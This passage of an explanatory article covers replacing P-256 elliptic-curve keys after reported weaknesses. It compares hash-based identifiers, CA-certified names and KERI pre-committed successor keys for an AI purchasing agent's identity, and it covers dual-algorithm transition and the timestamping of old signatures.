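Most website certificates last 90 days, and the deadline is 102 days after the announcement. More than 99% of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline. Their owners can switch at the next automatic renewal, and many will not notice the change.

Expiry helps only if the replacement certificate comes from a different chain. If a site renews on 20 December under the same P-256 CA, its new 90-day certificate runs until 20 March, five days too long. CAs that sell 90-day certificates so have until about 15 December to switch chains, or they will have to replace some certificates early.

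A CA can switch quickly if browsers already trust a second chain of its certificates that uses different keys. Otherwise it has to create new keys first, and a new root can take more than a year to reach browsers, as with Let's Encrypt's Root YR. Google Trust Services and iTrusChina have no intermediates on a larger curve. But Google Trust Services has a chain that uses RSA, an older kind of key based on a different mathematical problem, and now recommends it to customers, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026).

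A second article, *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026), gives three reasons why the web can move this fast: root programs can set a date and enforce it, most certificates expire soon and renew automatically, and browsers already accept the alternatives.

In the US caller ID system, phone companies sign a token for each call to confirm the caller's number, and 16 of the system's 19 root keys use the P-256 elliptic curve. A company can now get a P-384 certificate, but it can't use the new key to sign the standard token, which requires P-256. Every other phone company would first have to update its software to accept a second kind of token. If somebody learned to forge P-256 signatures before those updates, a fraudulent call could arrive marked as verified.

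### A weakness that nobody has described

Google did not explain why it chose P-256. The day before its announcement, the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency) and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum cryptography standards, whose algorithms are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Both companies plan to move their own systems to such algorithms by mid-2027.

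The link between these discoveries and P-256 is therefore an inference. NSA's advice accepts P-384 and P-521 for now but not P-256, which suggests a problem with smaller curves. Security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word for any system weaker than its designers intended. However, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015, so Google may simply have followed that list.

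Many experts favour a hypothesis from the cryptographer Alfred Menezes, according to kjfriedo, in *Anthropic a OpenAI potvrdili slabiny eliptických kriviek*. The best published attack on a curve with n possible private keys takes about √n steps. Menezes's hypothesis is that the new attack takes only about the cube root of n:

```
P-256, published attack:      √(2^256) = 2^128 steps
P-256, hypothetical attack:   ∛(2^256) ≈ 2^85 steps
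P-384, hypothetical attack:   ∛(2^384) = 2^128 steps
```

The hypothetical attack on P-256 would need trillions of times less work than the published one, but it would still take a million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, more than a thousand years. P-384 would then be about as strong as people had thought P-256 was. This would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384 and why Google is replacing the most valuable keys first. Hurst also infers from Google's choice that an attack must be expensive. But nobody has published such an attack, and this explanation could be wrong even though it fits the announcements.

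More detail may not come soon. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Reuters reported on 6 December that NSA had already shut down the AI companies' cryptography research. The vendor has to plan for a change of algorithm without knowing which algorithms are weak or how long it has.

### An identifier made from the key

Suppose the distributor has two years of orders from the purchasing agent, and the vendor now has to replace all its keys. Whether the distributor can still recognise the agent depends on how the vendor made the identifier.

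In *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, the design behind the simulated federation of eight organisations, each agent's identifier is a hash of its public key:

`identifier = SHA-256(public key)`

Nobody can claim another agent's identifier without its private key, and anyone can check the match without asking a registry. But a new key produces a completely different identifier:

```
old key  →  9c41e8...
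new key  →  e07b35...
```

The distributor would see a new agent with no history. The distributor's block on a misbehaving agent would stop working, and any permission from the hospital group that named the old identifier would no longer match the agent. The agent's certificate also names its organisation and role, so the distributor could still tell which vendor was responsible, but not which of that vendor's earlier agents this was.

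Nguyen and Husain left key replacement out of their design because none of the attacks they considered required it. They use Ed25519 keys instead of P-256 keys, but both rely on elliptic curves of about the same size. kjfriedo reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have already changed their default for new keys from Ed25519 to P-384.

The vendor could use the old key to sign a statement such as "9c41e8 is now e07b35", which is good enough for a routine replacement. But a thief who has worked out the old private key can sign a similar statement that names the thief's own identifier instead of e07b35. Both signatures would be valid, and the distributor could not tell from them which statement was genuine. The vendor has to link the old identifier to the new one before the algorithm fails, or use some other proof.

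### A registered name with replaceable keys

Websites avoid this problem because a domain name doesn't depend on any key. The vendor can generate a P-384 key, prove to a CA that it still controls `restock.vendor.example`, and get a new certificate. The distributor sees the same name before and after, so its order history, spending limits and blocks stay attached to that name.

The distributor then has to trust whoever connects the name to the key. Hardman objects that successive certificates have no cryptographic link to each other. The second certificate shows only that a CA was willing to sign for the name again. If the vendor forgot to renew its domain and a fraudster bought it, the fraudster could get a valid certificate and inherit the vendor's two years of good reputation.

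Storing the vendor's exact key and refusing all others would prevent this, but would also block every legitimate replacement. Google Cloud warned customers against accepting only a stored key in May 2026, when it was about to switch many of its services from an RSA chain to an elliptic-curve one for efficiency. Seven months later, Google Trust Services was recommending RSA again.

### A key that names its successor

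A third design, the Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), keeps one identifier through many keys without a registry. The vendor makes two key pairs at the start, A and B. It uses A and keeps B offline, where nobody can see even its public key. It then publishes a log that gives A's public key and a hash of B's:

```
entry 0:  current key A,  next key must match hash(B)
entry 1:  current key B,  next key must match hash(C)
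entry 2:  current key C,  next key must match hash(D)
```

The identifier is a hash of entry 0, so it never changes. To replace A, the vendor publishes entry 1, which reveals B. The distributor hashes B and, if the result matches the hash in entry 0, accepts B as the agent's new key. Each entry also contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without breaking the chain.

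If a thief works out A's private key from its public key, the thief can sign false orders but can't write entry 1, because that entry requires a key that matches the hash of B. The vendor can still move the agent to a safe key under the same identifier.

But the vendor may have made B with the same weak algorithm as A. Once entry 1 reveals B's public key, the thief can start trying to break it too. The vendor can make C with a post-quantum algorithm and publish entry 2 a minute after entry 1. That is soon enough if each key takes a month to break, but if it takes a few seconds, the thief might publish a rival entry first. Hardman acknowledges that safety here depends on winning this race. The vendor could avoid the race by making B with a post-quantum algorithm, since entry 0 contains only a hash of B.

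There are other limits:

- The thief can place orders with A until the vendor notices and replaces it.
- A distributor with an out-of-date copy of the log will still accept A. KERI therefore has independent servers, called witnesses, that sign receipts for new entries, and "watchers" that compare the witnesses' copies.
- If the vendor loses B, it can't replace A. A website owner who loses a key can just ask a CA for a new certificate.
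- As with a DID, somebody still has to check that the party in control of the identifier is the vendor.

KERI also has far fewer users than web certificates, so a small distributor might have trouble finding software that supports it.

### The purchasing agent after a forced change

| Design | Identifier after the change | What connects it to the old key | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the key | Different | Nothing, unless the vendor adds a link | The agent loses its history |
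| Registered name | Same | A CA's new certificate | The CA or domain registry lets the wrong party have the name |
| Committed successor | Same | The hash in the previous entry | The vendor loses the next key or reacts too late |

The distributor could use all three for different parts of the agent's identity. A hash of the key works well for the run number, because each copy gets a new number anyway. The product needs a registered name that people can read and search for.

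The successor method would suit the longer-lasting key that the vendor uses to vouch for its copies. When the vendor records that key in a public log, it could include a hash of the next one. The distributor would then accept a replacement only if it matched the hash and a CA had certified it, so a careless CA alone could not let a fraudster take over the vendor's name. The parties would need a slow fallback for a vendor that loses its next key, such as a phone call to a known contact and a week's wait before large orders.

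### Adding the new algorithm before removing the old

Chrome's deadline will not force the vendor to make any of these changes, so the distributor and its customers have to set their own date. Chrome's rule does not cover the vendor's identity service, which is a private CA, and most agents connect through software other than Chrome. Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, warned in October that Linux systems and software containers could take years to drop eMudhra's keys.

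The order of the steps matters:

1. The distributor updates its ordering system to accept both algorithms.
2. The vendor and the hospital group start signing with new keys.
3. The distributor counts how many orders still depend on old keys and contacts the senders.
4. On the agreed date, it refuses the old algorithm.

If the vendor switched to a new key before the distributor accepted it, the distributor would reject its orders. If the distributor never stopped accepting the old key, a thief who had broken that key could keep using it. Chromium's developers take a similar approach to post-quantum certificates. The first stage of the plan in *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap* (Benjamin and DeBlasio, 2026) adds new options without removing any old ones.

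The new signatures are much larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum algorithm, takes 3,309. An order with three signatures (on the agent's certificate, the hospital group's token and the order itself) would carry 9,927 bytes of signatures instead of 192. The extra size hardly matters for an $8,000 order, but it could slow an agent that checks thousands of prices an hour.

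Switching to new keys does not protect signatures made with the old ones. If the hospital group disputes a December 2026 order in 2029, and by then anyone can forge signatures using the 2026 algorithm, the signature on the order will no longer prove who sent it. The distributor can prepare by hashing each signed order into a Merkle tree and having an independent party keep a dated copy of the root. Hash functions rely on different mathematics from elliptic curves, so the distributor could still show that the signature existed before anyone could forge it.

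### A label with no key to break

A UDI contains no cryptographic key, so it doesn't become obsolete when an algorithm is broken. A hip implant's UDI will be as useful in a recall, and as easy to copy, in 2046 as in 2026, even if the P-256 elliptic curve has been broken by then.

The purchasing agent's name, `restock.vendor.example/4`, is equally durable if the distributor stores it as ordinary text beside each order. The distributor should check the signature when the order arrives, but file the order under the name. If it filed orders only under key fingerprints, and each copy of the agent made a new key with every 15-minute credential, a recall covering one copy over one year could require searching for 35,040 fingerprints.
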